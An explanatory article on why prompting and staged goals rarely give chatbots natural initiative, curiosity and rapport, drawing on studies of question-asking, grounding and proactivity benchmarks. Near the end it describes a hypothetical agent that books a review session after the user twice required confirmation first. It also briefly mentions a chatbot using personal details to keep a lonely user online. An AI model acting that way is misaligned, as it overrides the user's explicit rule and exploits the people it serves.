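# Why prompts and staged goals struggle to give a chatbot initiative, curiosity and natural rapport

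## What initiative, curiosity and relationship-building mean in a conversation

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in text or speech. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Usually the user writes something, the chatbot replies, and nothing more happens until the user writes again. Developers of companion apps, tutoring programs and general assistants often want a chatbot that also raises topics, takes an interest in the user and grows familiar over weeks of contact, as an acquaintance would. The obvious approach is to tell the model to do this, either with a plain instruction ("be curious about the user") or with a list of steps to work through. The result can feel mechanical, partly because of how the models work and partly because of what people expect from anyone they talk to.

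Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a packing list for a weekend in the hills, and mentions that she is taking her father's old compass. In one version, the chatbot gives her the list and asks, "What's your favourite place to hike?" She answers that she rarely gets out because she works nights. The chatbot says that sounds tough and asks what she does to relax. She ignores the question and asks whether to bring a gas stove or a spirit stove. The chatbot gives a sensible answer, then asks, "Do you have any pets?"

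In the other version, the chatbot's list includes a warning that compass needles sometimes reverse polarity in storage, so she should check hers before relying on it. The chatbot also asks why she chose that compass when her phone has one. She writes that her father carried it over the same ridge in 1981 and she has his notes. The chatbot suggests comparing the notes with a current map, since paths move in forty years. "Will do," she writes. "Gas or spirit stove?" The chatbot answers her question without mentioning her father.

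### Scripted and organic behaviour

Both chatbots are friendly, and the one with the stock questions asks more questions, but they would fit just as well if some other hiker had written the woman's messages. Scripted behaviour follows the instruction's schedule and would be much the same whatever the user had said. Organic behaviour depends on what the user has said and stops when the reason for it is gone. "Organic" describes a pattern in the messages, however a developer produced it.

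Psychologists made a similar distinction in human behaviour long before language models. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, call behaviour responsive when the emerging context affects it, including what the other person has just said or done. They contrast it with "ballistic" action, which, once started, runs its course regardless of events. A novice therapist who blurts out phrases from a treatment manual, with little awareness of the client's state, is their example of someone close to ballistic. In their account, a therapist can direct a session firmly and still be responsive by fitting each step to the client. They don't treat responsiveness as a virtue, since a hostile cross-examiner also watches the other person closely. By their definition, a chatbot that picked up every detail in order to keep a lonely user online would be responsive too.

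*Causal Preferences as a Factor in the Choice and Diagnosis* (Patch, 1988) summarises an older scheme by the psychologists Jones and Gerard, which classifies interactions by whether each person's next move comes from their own agenda, the other's last move, or both. In a pseudo interaction, both people follow only their own agendas. In an asymmetrical one, one person follows an agenda and the other merely reacts. In a reactive one, both merely react, and in a mutual one, each person does both. Patch calls the relationship between a high-pressure car salesman and a customer a pseudo one, because the salesman performs a rehearsed routine and the influence is not mutual. To show natural initiative, a chatbot must both follow an agenda and react to the user, which is much harder to specify than only answering or only working through a fixed list of questions.

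### Three words for observable behaviour

Initiative means saying or doing something useful or interesting that the user has not asked for. Research papers usually call it proactivity. The warning about the compass needle is an example, even though it contains no question.

Curiosity is a riskier word because it suggests a feeling. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) use it for observable behaviour and attribute no psychological state to the model. In that sense, a curiosity-oriented question explores reasons, assumptions, alternatives or perspectives, as "why that compass?" does. They distinguish such questions from those that settle task details and from engagement-maintenance questions, which serve only to continue the chat ("Would you like me to continue?").

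Relationship-building is behaviour that depends on earlier exchanges, such as asking a user the next week how their visit to the ridge went, skipping an explanation they no longer need, or moving to personal subjects once they have done so. A builder can measure all three behaviours without settling whether anything inside a model amounts to interest or affection.

### Rapport between people

The standard for these qualities comes from human conversation. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) describes rapport as a combination of mutual attention, positivity and coordination. These components usually occur together, but one can be present without another. Teenage boys squaring up to each other pay close attention without any warmth. Pedestrians at a busy crossing coordinate their movements without taking any interest in one another. Old friends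 in a heated argument may be perfectly coordinated but not at all positive.

In this account, rapport exists only in the interaction. Some people are good at creating it, but it is not a personality trait. Many builders begin with a list of adjectives ("warm, attentive, curious"), which is a problem because such a list describes only one party.

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal also propose that the importance of each component changes as two people get to know each other. At a first meeting, people expect some awkwardness and judge rapport mainly by friendliness and attention. Later, they expect the conversation to run smoothly, with fewer misunderstandings, and care less about constant pleasantness. A person can fake friendliness and attention, and the other may well feel rapport as a result. Coordination is harder to produce at will because it depends on being able to take the other's point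 of view.

This part of the article is theoretical and offers the change in weights as a proposal to test. It is about face-to-face signals such as gaze, posture and the timing of speech. A text chat has fewer signs of coordination: the length of a reply, its timing, and the choice to pursue a subject or leave it alone. Still, if the proposal holds for chatbots, a pleasant manner should be enough for a chatbot's first conversation but help much less in the tenth.

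Chatbot researchers have adopted the definition. Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, quote it and then measure rapport with a questionnaire that the human fills in after the chat, including items about feeling a bond with the agent. This is workable, but it records only the human's side, while the definition describes rapport as mutual.

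### Questions and liking

The best evidence on how questions affect a conversation comes from Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*. In their first experiment, 199 pairs of strangers chatted by instant message for 15 minutes to get to know each other. The experimenters secretly told one member of each pair to ask either at least nine questions or at most four. The two groups averaged 10.2 and 4.3 questions. Afterwards, their partners gave the frequent askers a mean liking score of 5.79 and the infrequent askers 5.31, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. In a second experiment with 169 pairs, the experimenters instructed both people. Frequent askers were again liked more, scoring 6.02 to the others' 5.79, regardless of how many questions the partner rating them had asked.

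Research assistants then sorted the questions in all 368 conversations by type. A follow-up question encourages the partner to say more about what they have just said, such as asking someone who mentions a planned trip to Canada whether they have been before. A full-switch question changes the subject. In one transcript, a participant says they work at a dry cleaner's and the partner asks what they like doing for fun, which resembles the chatbot's question about pets. Only follow-up questions predicted liking. Coders rated people who asked more full-switch questions as less responsive, meaning that they showed less understanding, validation and care. The experimenters randomised the number of questions but let participants choose the type, so the finding about types is a correlation.

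The instruction to "ask at least nine questions" is crude, but it worked with people, and the types of questions they asked suggest why. Follow-ups made up 41.5% of the questions from people told to ask many, against 28% from those told to ask few, though nobody had told them to ask follow-ups. Huang and colleagues suspect that people who asked more questions drew out more information, which then gave them something to follow up on. A builder who puts the same quota in a chatbot's prompt is relying on the model to ask follow-ups without being told to, as people did.

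Even with a quota, the frequent askers put a question in only 39% of their messages in the first experiment and 46% in the second, compared with about 28% for participants without instructions. A chatbot that ends every message with a question asks far more often than that, even allowing for its longer messages. Huang and colleagues suspected that liking falls again when someone asks too much and reveals too little, but they did not test this.

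In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, described companions that ended each turn with a follow-up question. One man told his companion that he felt a bit down, talked about it and said that her words had made him feel better. The companion still asked him to describe the feeling further and offered options to choose from. Such questions are follow-ups in form, since they refer to what the user has said, but they are scripted because the companion keeps asking them when there is no longer a reason to.

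Huang and colleagues also showed the transcripts of the second experiment to 612 outside readers. These readers liked the frequent askers no better than the others, and preferred the people who had answered many questions. People seem to like a frequent asker more only when they are the ones being asked, so someone who judges a chatbot by reading its logs may miss the effect.

A third study, of speed dating, is more doubtful. People who asked more follow-up questions got more offers of a second date, but the association largely disappeared once the analysis controlled for stable differences between daters, so likeable people may just ask more questions. Kluger and Malloy (2019), in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior*, reanalysed the data and attributed about a third of the variation in question-asking to the particular pair. They also found that follow-up and switch questions largely went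 together, and they objected that a second date is not the same as liking. Yeomans, Brooks and colleagues (2019), in *It helps to ask*, replied that the critics had tested the wrong variables. This dispute does not undermine the two experiments, and neither does a later independent audit, which found minor reporting errors but confirmed the conclusions, according to *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*.

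### Self-disclosure

People get acquainted partly by asking questions and partly through self-disclosure, which means telling the other person something personal about oneself. The standard account is social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in a 1973 book. They argued that communication grows in breadth, the variety of topics, before it grows in depth, the intimacy with which people discuss them. EBSCO's reference article *Self-disclosure* adds that confiding too early may make the listener withdraw, while an old friend who holds back a problem as too personal can cause offence. The right amount to disclose depends on the two people's history.

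The process is also reciprocal, since lasting intimacy requires continual and mutual vulnerability, according to First Look's *Social Penetration Theory*. The theory is weakest in its assumption that relationships progress steadily from shallow to deep. Punyanunt-Carter (2022), in *Social penetration theory*, reports the criticism that they move back and forth between stages. A chatbot checklist based on the theory would build in this disputed assumption.

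A checklist can nonetheless bring people closer. Huang and colleagues describe earlier laboratory work in which pairs of strangers went through a fixed list of increasingly intimate questions, such as what they valued most in a friendship and what their most treasured memory was. The pairs grew closer even though every question changed the subject. But both people had agreed to the procedure, and both answered every question. A chatbot that works through such a list usually leaves all the answering to the user. It can disclose something in return, and Oh and colleagues cite experiments in which users then disclosed more themselves. The benefit depended on whether the chatbot's disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate.

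### The parts of a chat model

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece based on the text so far, the program picks one, and the process repeats. A chat model is a language model that developers have adapted to write one side of a conversation. Each message from the user or the chatbot is a turn.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads ahead of the conversation each time it replies. The app's developer writes it, and the user normally does not see it. The system prompt and the conversation so far must fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Anything outside the window has no effect on the reply, so a chatbot can recall last month's conversation only if a program has stored a record of it and put that record back into the window.

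Training changes a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, while prompting leaves them as they were. Post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text, turns it into an assistant with a character. One form is fine-tuning, in which developers continue the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in the style they want. Another is learning from human ratings. People compare replies and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the chat model so that its replies score higher with the second model.

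### The builder's options

Developers who want a chatbot to show initiative usually start with the easiest measure, which is to write the trait into the system prompt. If the chatbot then turns out eager but aimless, they next try staged goals, also called goal scaffolding. These are conversational aims to meet in order, such as greeting the user, finding a shared interest and asking about family. After that, they add components around the model, mainly a mechanism that decides when the chatbot should speak and a memory it can refer to. Training the behaviour into the model takes more resources and requires examples or ratings that reward the right thing.

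The builder then has to test the result. Human raters can rate messages for abruptness, meaning how out of place they are in the conversation so far. Since human raters are slow and expensive, builders also use language models as simulated users, which play the user's part, and as LLM judges, which score another model's conversations.

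## Why a chat model waits to be asked

Chatbots wait partly because the program around the model runs it only when a message arrives. The model then writes until it produces a marker that ends its turn. After that it is not running, so nothing in the system registers that a day has passed or that the user had an exam this morning. Even a system prompt that describes an eager, talkative friend cannot make such a chatbot open a conversation. A developer has to write software that runs the model at other times, such as a set time of day.

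The program explains only why the model is silent between messages. Within a reply, the model can raise any subject, and the warning about the compass needle needed no extra software. Chat models still tend to do little more than the user asked for in the latest message. The usual explanation is how developers train them.

### Ratings of single replies

In post-training, human raters usually compare only candidate next replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that a question is hard to judge this way because its value appears only after the user answers it. They suspect that raters therefore prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each answered a query about "football" by assuming one meaning of the word without checking.

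Suppose a user asks for ideas for her sister's birthday present, and a rater scores two candidate replies out of 10. The first lists popular presents and gets a 7. The second asks what the sister has been spending her time on lately and gets a 5, because the user still has no ideas. But if the chatbot sends the second reply, the user answers that her sister has taken up birdwatching, and the chatbot's next suggestions get a 9.

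| First reply | Rating of the first reply | Rating of the answer the user ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7 | 7 |
| Question | 5 | 9 |

Raters who judge single replies reward the direct answer, because it scores 7 and the question scores 5. Over many thousands of such comparisons, their ratings train a model to answer at once. Raters who judge whole conversations by what the user ends up with reward the question, because it then scores 9 against the direct answer's 7.

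The whole-conversation rater's verdict depends on how the conversation is scored. Averaging the scores for each reply would give both conversations a 7. A rater who counted the user's time might take off 3 points for the extra exchange, which would make the direct answer win. The 9 also assumes that the model answers well once the user has clarified. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on conversations about financial data. The models quickly got better at deciding whether to ask, but answering well after the clarification was at least as large an obstacle.

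A reply can also contain both an answer and a question, as the hiker's packing list did. Someone rating that reply alone would have seen "why that compass?" but not the story about her father's notes that it drew out, so they would have had little reason to reward the question.

Zhang and colleagues tested part of their argument by training three small open models to ask clarifying questions about short factual queries. In one version, an existing reward model, built from 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, ranked the candidate questions. In the other, simulated users answered each question, the model replied, and the ranking depended on how often the users got the answer they wanted. On a 100-point measure of how well the final answers matched the users' expectations, the three models scored 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 with the first version and 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 with the second. Single-reply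 ratings are evidently worse than simulated conversations at identifying useful questions. Studies of grounding offer better evidence on whether such ratings also favour answers over questions.

### How often models ask

Grounding is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted three ways of doing it: clarifying what someone meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what they said. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for charitable donations. For each message by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write its own version from the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the three kinds of grounding in the human and GPT-3.5 messages.

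On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. The gap was wide in emotional support, the setting closest to a companion app. Human supporters asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for the model. The supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did. In the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers (11.6% and 12.0%), but rarely at the same points.

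The models are old, but the study's post-training results are still useful. The researchers trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. Fine-tuning on example conversations had no measurable effect on how well the model's grounding acts coincided with the human ones. Training on preferences then made the match steadily worse. In the emotional-support conversations, follow-up questions fell from 20.0% to 16.0% of messages, while bare acknowledgements such as "I see" rose from 12.1% to 19.1%.

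A likely reason is that 13.8% of the preferred replies in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Those preferences were synthetic, so they are weak evidence about human raters. But the researchers also examined models that others had trained on human feedback, and again found fewer grounding acts and a poorer match with people after preference training. Instructing GPT-3.5 to ask more raised its follow-ups to 42.3% of messages, far above the human rate, but its agreement with people about when to ask remained poor.

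In a later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) analysed logs of real use from ChatGPT models and Bing Chat, along with a collection in which a person played the assistant. They report that models were three times less likely than people to clarify and about sixteen times less likely to follow up. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants.

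Both ratios compare the models with their own users, who have more reason to follow up because the task is theirs. The human assistants are a fairer comparison. They clarified in 2% of their turns, the same as the models, so the threefold gap does not show that a person in the assistant's role would clarify more. The gap in follow-ups is better evidence of a difference between models and people in that role. Users followed up 15.6 times as often as a model assistant did, but only 1.7 times as often as a human assistant.

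Misunderstandings also tended to cluster. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of opening messages corrected or restated an earlier request. After one such message, the user's next message also did so 30% of the time. An early question from the model might prevent some of these misunderstandings, although difficult tasks would produce the same clustering.

The researchers then built a test, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in the ChatGPT logs. They sorted the requests by whether they called for a question, using a model they had trained to predict the user's next move. On requests that needed no question, chat models behaved correctly 96.1% of the time. On the rest, they asked the appropriate kind of question 2.2% of the time. The sorting depends on the predictions, which were modestly better than chance overall, but the researchers kept the cases where the prediction was correct and most confident.

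Newer models behave much the same way. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked a question in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. The researchers also blame training that rewards direct answers within a single turn.

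### Initiative that is not a question

Nearly all this evidence concerns questions, mostly ones that clarify what the user wants, but initiative includes more than asking questions. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on needs that a user has implied but not stated. It contains 198 written dialogues with 624 triggers of three kinds, which are the points where the benchmark scores the model's reply.

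An emergent trigger comes early in the conversation and depends on one detail. For example, a user asks what belongs in a design review package for a street project and mentions that the coordinator is away this week. A reply passes if it warns that the absence could delay the schedule.

A critical trigger comes in the middle and requires the model to combine details. For example, a user who has been planning food for a two-night trip mentions some ripe tomatoes that need using up. The model should work out that the tomatoes will not keep until the user gets home.

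A recovery trigger comes after the user signals that the task is done. In one dialogue, a user who has been preparing an art installation writes that the paperwork is final and that they will load the hatchback after work. A reply that wishes them luck fails. A better reply uses what the user said to offer something new, such as a suggestion to pack the car in reverse order of installation so that the things needed first come out first.

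Language models play every part in these dialogues. A planner decides what the user will reveal, normally at most one important detail per message. Before the assistant replies, the planner also decides whether to score the reply and writes a rubric stating what would count as a pass, partial pass or fail. Because the rubric is written first, nobody can adjust it to suit the reply. A second model turns the plan into the user's messages, in one of 24 styles from terse to chatty. The assistant sees only the conversation, so it cannot tailor its reply to the rubric.

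Gemini 2.5 Pro played the assistant when the researchers created the dialogues. They then had 16 models each write a new reply at every trigger, and GPT-5.4 scored the replies against the original rubrics. GPT-5.4's verdict matched the majority verdict of human raters exactly on 29 of 45 sampled triggers and differed by more than one step on only three. The table gives the percentage of triggers that each of six models passed.

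| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 25.9 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

While a task is under way, the stronger models notice much that the user has not spelled out, but they mostly stop noticing once the user signals that it is finished. GPT-5.5 did best on these "recovery" triggers, passing 37.2%, while 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20%. The researchers classified 1,079 failed recovery replies from eight models and found that 45% repeated work already delivered and 44% were pleasant farewells without substance.

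### Policy and ability

Harfi and colleagues conclude that the recovery scores reflect differences in policy, meaning what a model does by default, as well as in ability. Their main evidence is that recovery scores are less closely related than emergent and critical scores to six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The average correlation with those benchmarks was 0.51 for recovery scores, 0.80 for emergent scores and 0.86 for critical scores, where 1 would mean that one score perfectly predicted the other. Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on one coding benchmark and came within four points of it on another and on a mathematics contest, but passed only a fifth as many recovery triggers. For 15 of the 16 models, the pass rate did not decline when the relevant detail was further back in the conversation, so forgetting does not explain the failures either.

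The correlation is less certain than the individual comparisons. With only 16 models, the plausible range for the average is 0.29 to 0.71, and most recovery scores are too low to vary much. Ability clearly matters at the bottom of the table, where an 8-billion-parameter model passed 1% of the triggers. The size of GPT-5.5's lead is also doubtful, because GPT-5.4, from the same developer, wrote the rubrics and judged the replies. When other developers' models judged part of the material, GPT-5.5 still came first, but its lead in recovery score, with partial passes counted as half, shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with one judge and 5.0 with the other.

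In a more direct test, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same conversations again, with the rubric's criteria for each recovery trigger in its instructions. Eight people compared the new and original replies side by side without knowing which was which. They preferred the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that were not ties. Even where the original reply had already passed, they chose the new one 70% of the time. One rater, who spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair, mostly chose the originals, and without that person's answers the figure rises to 89.5%.

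The model could therefore write a better reply than the one it gave by default. Harfi and colleagues take this as evidence that the default reply was not the best the model could do. They acknowledge that the rubric also signals that the reply will be graded, and that they tested only one model and one kind of trigger. But because they wrote a separate rubric for each trigger, based on details in that conversation, the rubric may also have shown the model which detail to pick up. A model that can write a good remark about the hatchback after such a hint might not have thought of it alone.

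The 80% is also weaker evidence of what users want than it first appears. The raters had to choose the reply that was "more helpful and proactive", and the word "proactive" favours replies that add something. They were also reading other people's conversations. In the experiments on question-asking, participants liked frequent askers, but outside readers did not share that preference.

Other work supports the policy reading without relying on rubrics. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Some of the recognition reflects a bias towards calling questions ambiguous, since many models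 also gave that label to clear ones. In the Rifts study, a small Llama model's score rose to 54.5% with an instruction to clarify or follow up, which was added only when the predictor expected it to be needed. Chat models without the instruction averaged 23.2%.

In that experiment, however, the predictor chose when to ask and what kind of question to ask. Prompted models do worse when they make these choices themselves. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly describe questions that stay close to what the user has already said, or are so generic that they rarely move the conversation forward.

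Size alone does not seem to make a model good at asking questions. Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to choose search questions by how much useful evidence they led to. On two of three tests, it found more of the required evidence than a prompted model 15 times larger that asked the same number of questions. It had more difficulty learning when to stop asking than what to ask.

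More recent models still fall short on initiative when they work as agents, programs that act for a user through tools. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.1 on one measure of proactive work, the highest of any model tested, but scored only about 52 on two others. Every other model scored below 20% on one of those two.

The policy reading is correct but incomplete for the stronger models, which hold back useful things that they are able to write. A builder's permission may not be enough, because the model must also find the right moment and the right detail. In the most encouraging experiments, a rubric or a predictor supplied at least part of that.

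### When waiting is right

For many requests, the default of answering directly is what the user needs. The Rifts test includes one user who wants to know which of two slogans is better and another who is converting one type of data to another in a program. A question would only delay them. In the invented ratings, a direct answer to either request would already get a 9. Users also often prefer a direct answer even when a question might have improved it, which matters once a builder instructs the model to ask more.

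Asking can also give the user work that the model could do itself. Levy and colleagues describe a simulated shop customer who wants to change the size of the boots in an order and can give a name and postcode, but not the order number or email address. A prompted agent asked for the missing details sixteen times and never changed the size. After training, the same model took better initiative by looking up the account from the name and postcode and finding the order itself.

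A farewell is a harder case. A user who says everything is finished may welcome a tip about loading the car, or may want to leave. ProactBench cannot distinguish these users, because a model must always add something to pass a recovery trigger. A model that delayed every departing user with a relevant suggestion could get full marks. Harfi and colleagues say the aim should be to learn when initiative is welcome, not to maximise it. They also note that norms about unsolicited advice vary between cultures, while all their simulated users are American.

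Personal questions also pose a privacy risk. Both grounding studies warn that a model that asks more questions may lead people to reveal sensitive information they had not meant to share. This applies especially to emotional support, where the shortage of follow-up questions was also among the clearest.

Unasked help is most intrusive when the chatbot can act as well as talk. In a scenario from *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, a user takes a language class after work and connects the class app and a calendar to an agent. The agent can book short review sessions and set reminders, but on the first day and again on the third, the user tells it to always get confirmation before doing either. If the agent then books a suitable session without asking, it breaks the only rule the user gave it, even though the booking is useful.

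## Writing curiosity and initiative into the system prompt

Editing the system prompt is the easiest way to change how a chatbot converses, because the change takes effect with the next reply and needs no training data. A careful builder decides which questions the chatbot should ask, writes the instruction, reads the replies and revises. Many builders instead start with a line such as "be curious about the user", which leaves the meaning of curiosity up to the model.

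### Deciding which questions to ask for

Borah and colleagues sort the questions that chatbots ask into twelve types, based on what each question does in the conversation. Six of the types are curiosity-oriented.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-oriented | Information gap | "What problem does it solve?" |
| | Causal | "Why did this happen?" |
| | Exploratory | "What else might explain this?" |
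| | Reflective | "What assumptions are you making?" |
| | Perspective-taking | "How might they interpret this?" |
| | Counterfactual | "What if the context changed?" |
| Managing the task or chat | Context request | "What topic should this be about?" |
| | Clarification | "What do you mean by X?" |
| | Task management | "What format should I use?" |
| | Engagement maintenance | "Would you like me to continue?" |
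| Problematic | Privacy probing | "Can you share personal details?" |
| | Leading | "Isn't this clearly best?" |

The purpose of a question determines its type. Asking for a missing file manages the task, and asking what evidence would change the user's mind explores a gap in knowledge. The scheme's twelve types draw mainly on research into learning and reasoning, and none of them suits getting-acquainted questions such as "Do you have any pets?" well. The builder of a companion app would have to add a type for personal questions and decide when they are appropriate.

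The researchers applied the scheme to four public collections of conversations. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT contain chats between people and models. Volunteers wrote both sides of the conversations in OASST1, so that collection shows how people ask questions when they play the assistant. A program picked out every sentence that looked like a question. GPT-5-mini then discarded those that did not address the user, such as dialogue in a story, and classified the rest. Human annotators agreed with 92% of its decisions about whether a question was curiosity-oriented.

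Borah and colleagues report that 17–28% of the questions were curiosity-oriented. The share depends on what counts as a question, but it is below half in every collection. In their detailed counts, it is 16.8–26.2% of all the sentences that the program picked out, including false hits. Among only the questions that GPT-5-mini confirmed, it is 21% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 28% for OASST1, 29% for ShareGPT and 39% for WildChat.

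These chats come from models of the GPT-4 and Claude 2 generation or earlier, and newer models may behave differently. Among the older models, the share ranged from 20% for a small Llama 2 model to 54% for GPT-4, excluding problematic and unclear questions. The comparison is loose because people brought different topics to each model.

When the models did ask a curiosity-oriented question, it was usually about missing information, causes or alternatives. They seldom asked users to examine an assumption, consider someone else's view or imagine a changed situation. The share of questions that were curiosity-oriented also varied by topic. In WildChat, it was 69.5% for questions that followed an argument or a piece of reasoning, although the researchers identified topics only by keywords.

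### How people respond to such questions

The researchers paired each curiosity-oriented question with another kind of question from the same model family on the same broad topic, then compared users' next messages. In the three collections with model-written replies, these messages were about 3 to 11 words longer after a curiosity-oriented question. GPT-5-mini also classed them as curious more often, by 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points. In OASST1, that difference was only 1.5 points.

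However, the pairs were not closely matched. In WildChat and ShareGPT, the replies with curiosity-oriented questions were considerably longer than the others, which gave users more to respond to. A separate analysis of users' next five messages found no statistically significant difference. The association was strongest among users who were already reasoning or exploring in their previous message. Borah and colleagues think the questions may amplify existing interest. If so, they will do little for someone who just wants a fact.

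They then had fifty participants in the United States make 230 judgements of real user messages, each shown with three possible replies: the direct answer from the logs, a question that managed the task or chat, and a curiosity-oriented question. In one example, the user is considering a career change and fears regretting it. The curiosity-oriented reply asks what would be hardest to give up about the current job and what the user hopes a new career would make possible.

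Participants mostly preferred the direct answer and found it the most natural. But when choosing which reply would make them want to keep thinking or asking about the topic, they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question. Reflective and exploratory questions did best, and causal ones did worst. Participants were more open to questions when the user brought a dilemma, creative work or the framing of research than when the user requested an explanation.

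A question counted as useful to a participant if it made them curious, it did not feel burdensome or unsafe, and they thought a follow-up was at least acceptable. The researchers classified a question only when at least two participants, and at least two-thirds of those who voted on it, agreed. By that standard, 18 questions were useful, 39 were not, and 36 remained undecided.

The test put the questions at a disadvantage. The replies that asked something contained no answer, so participants had to choose between getting help and being asked a question. A chatbot can do both, as the hiker's did. The direct answer also always appeared first on the screen and the curiosity-oriented question last. However, participants only predicted that a question would keep them talking. They were judging other people's messages, and nobody had to continue the conversation.

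The study supports building chatbots that answer first and save questions for open-ended matters. It also gives builders a reason to be wary of "why" questions, the plainest form of curiosity, because they were the least welcome.

### From a naive instruction to a conditional one

Suppose a woman writes that her bread has come out flat since she moved house, and asks how long the dough should rise. The system prompt tells the chatbot to be warm, be curious about the user and ask questions. A typical reply compliments her on baking her own bread, gives a rising time and ends with "What got you into baking? Do you have a favourite loaf?"

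Both questions follow the instruction, but a chatbot could ask them of anyone who mentions bread, and the answers wouldn't help with the flat loaf. The reply also doesn't address the most informative thing she wrote, that the trouble began when she moved.

A builder who reads this reply might try adding "ask relevant questions", but the model could reasonably treat a question about a favourite loaf as relevant. It is better to describe what must be true before the chatbot asks anything:

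> Answer the user's question first. Then, if the user has mentioned something whose explanation could change your advice, or which they clearly want to talk about, ask one short question about it. Otherwise, end after the answer. If the user ignores your question, drop it and do not replace it with another.

With this instruction, the chatbot might give the rising time, explain that dough rises more slowly in the cold, and ask whether the new kitchen is cooler than the old one. If she had asked only how long dough takes to rise, it should give the time and stop. The instruction's last sentence is for cases like the companion that kept asking about a man's low mood after he had said he felt better.

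The same form can be used for initiative other than asking questions. "If the user's plan has a problem they have not noticed, mention it in one sentence" gives the model something to look for, which "be proactive" does not. This wording is an example that no experiment has tested, and both versions still rely on the model to apply the condition well. The builder therefore has to read replies to many different messages, including ones that don't call for a question.

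### Why an instruction sets a rate

Borah and colleagues tested how much an instruction can change the questions a model asks. They gave GPT-5-mini 80 messages from the material for their human study, choosing messages where a question might have helped but the original model hadn't asked one. The model replied to each message under three instructions: to answer directly, to ask questions when needed, and to ask curiosity-oriented questions. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained each kind of question.

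| Instruction | Any question | Curiosity-oriented question | Other question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 7.5 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Ask if needed | 96.2 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Be curious | 97.5 | 83.8 | 11.2 |

When told to ask questions when needed, the model did so in 77 of 80 replies. Explicitly requesting curiosity added only one more, but it raised the number of replies with a curiosity-oriented question from 42 to 67. This suggests that it helps for builders to name the kind of question they want.

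The researchers describe the test as preliminary, and they did not measure whether the questions were useful. They also chose messages that seemed to invite a question, so a high rate of questions is partly appropriate. A fair test of "if needed" would include messages that don't need a question. Still, participants in the human study agreed that a question was useful for only 18 of 93 items from much the same material. They saw different questions from GPT-5-mini's, so the two results can't be compared item by item, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model asked more often than people would have liked.

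A standing instruction tends to have this effect because it is the same text at every reply. The builder wrote it before the user had said anything, so it cannot contain the detail that would make a question worth asking. It can make the model more likely to ask questions, but unless the model is good at telling a puzzling remark from a simple request, it becomes more likely to ask them after both.

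Adjusting the rate does not solve this, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 20 of 100 messages deserve a question, and that a chatbot asks after 96 of them without regard to which. It will ask in about 19 of the right places and 77 of the wrong ones. The builder then adds "ask only occasionally", and the chatbot asks only 20 questions. If it is still no better at choosing, 4 will be in the right places and 16 in the wrong ones. Four-fifths of its questions are still pointless, and it now misses 16 of the 20 good opportunities.

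Real models do better than chance, by a margin that depends on the model and the task. The stronger results in the Rifts and ProactBench experiments came from instructions that changed with the conversation. A system prompt can only approximate this by stating when each instruction applies.

When revising the prompt, a builder can learn more by looking for the words in the user's message that prompted each of the chatbot's questions than by counting the questions. If no words prompted a question, the instruction needs a better condition for when to ask.

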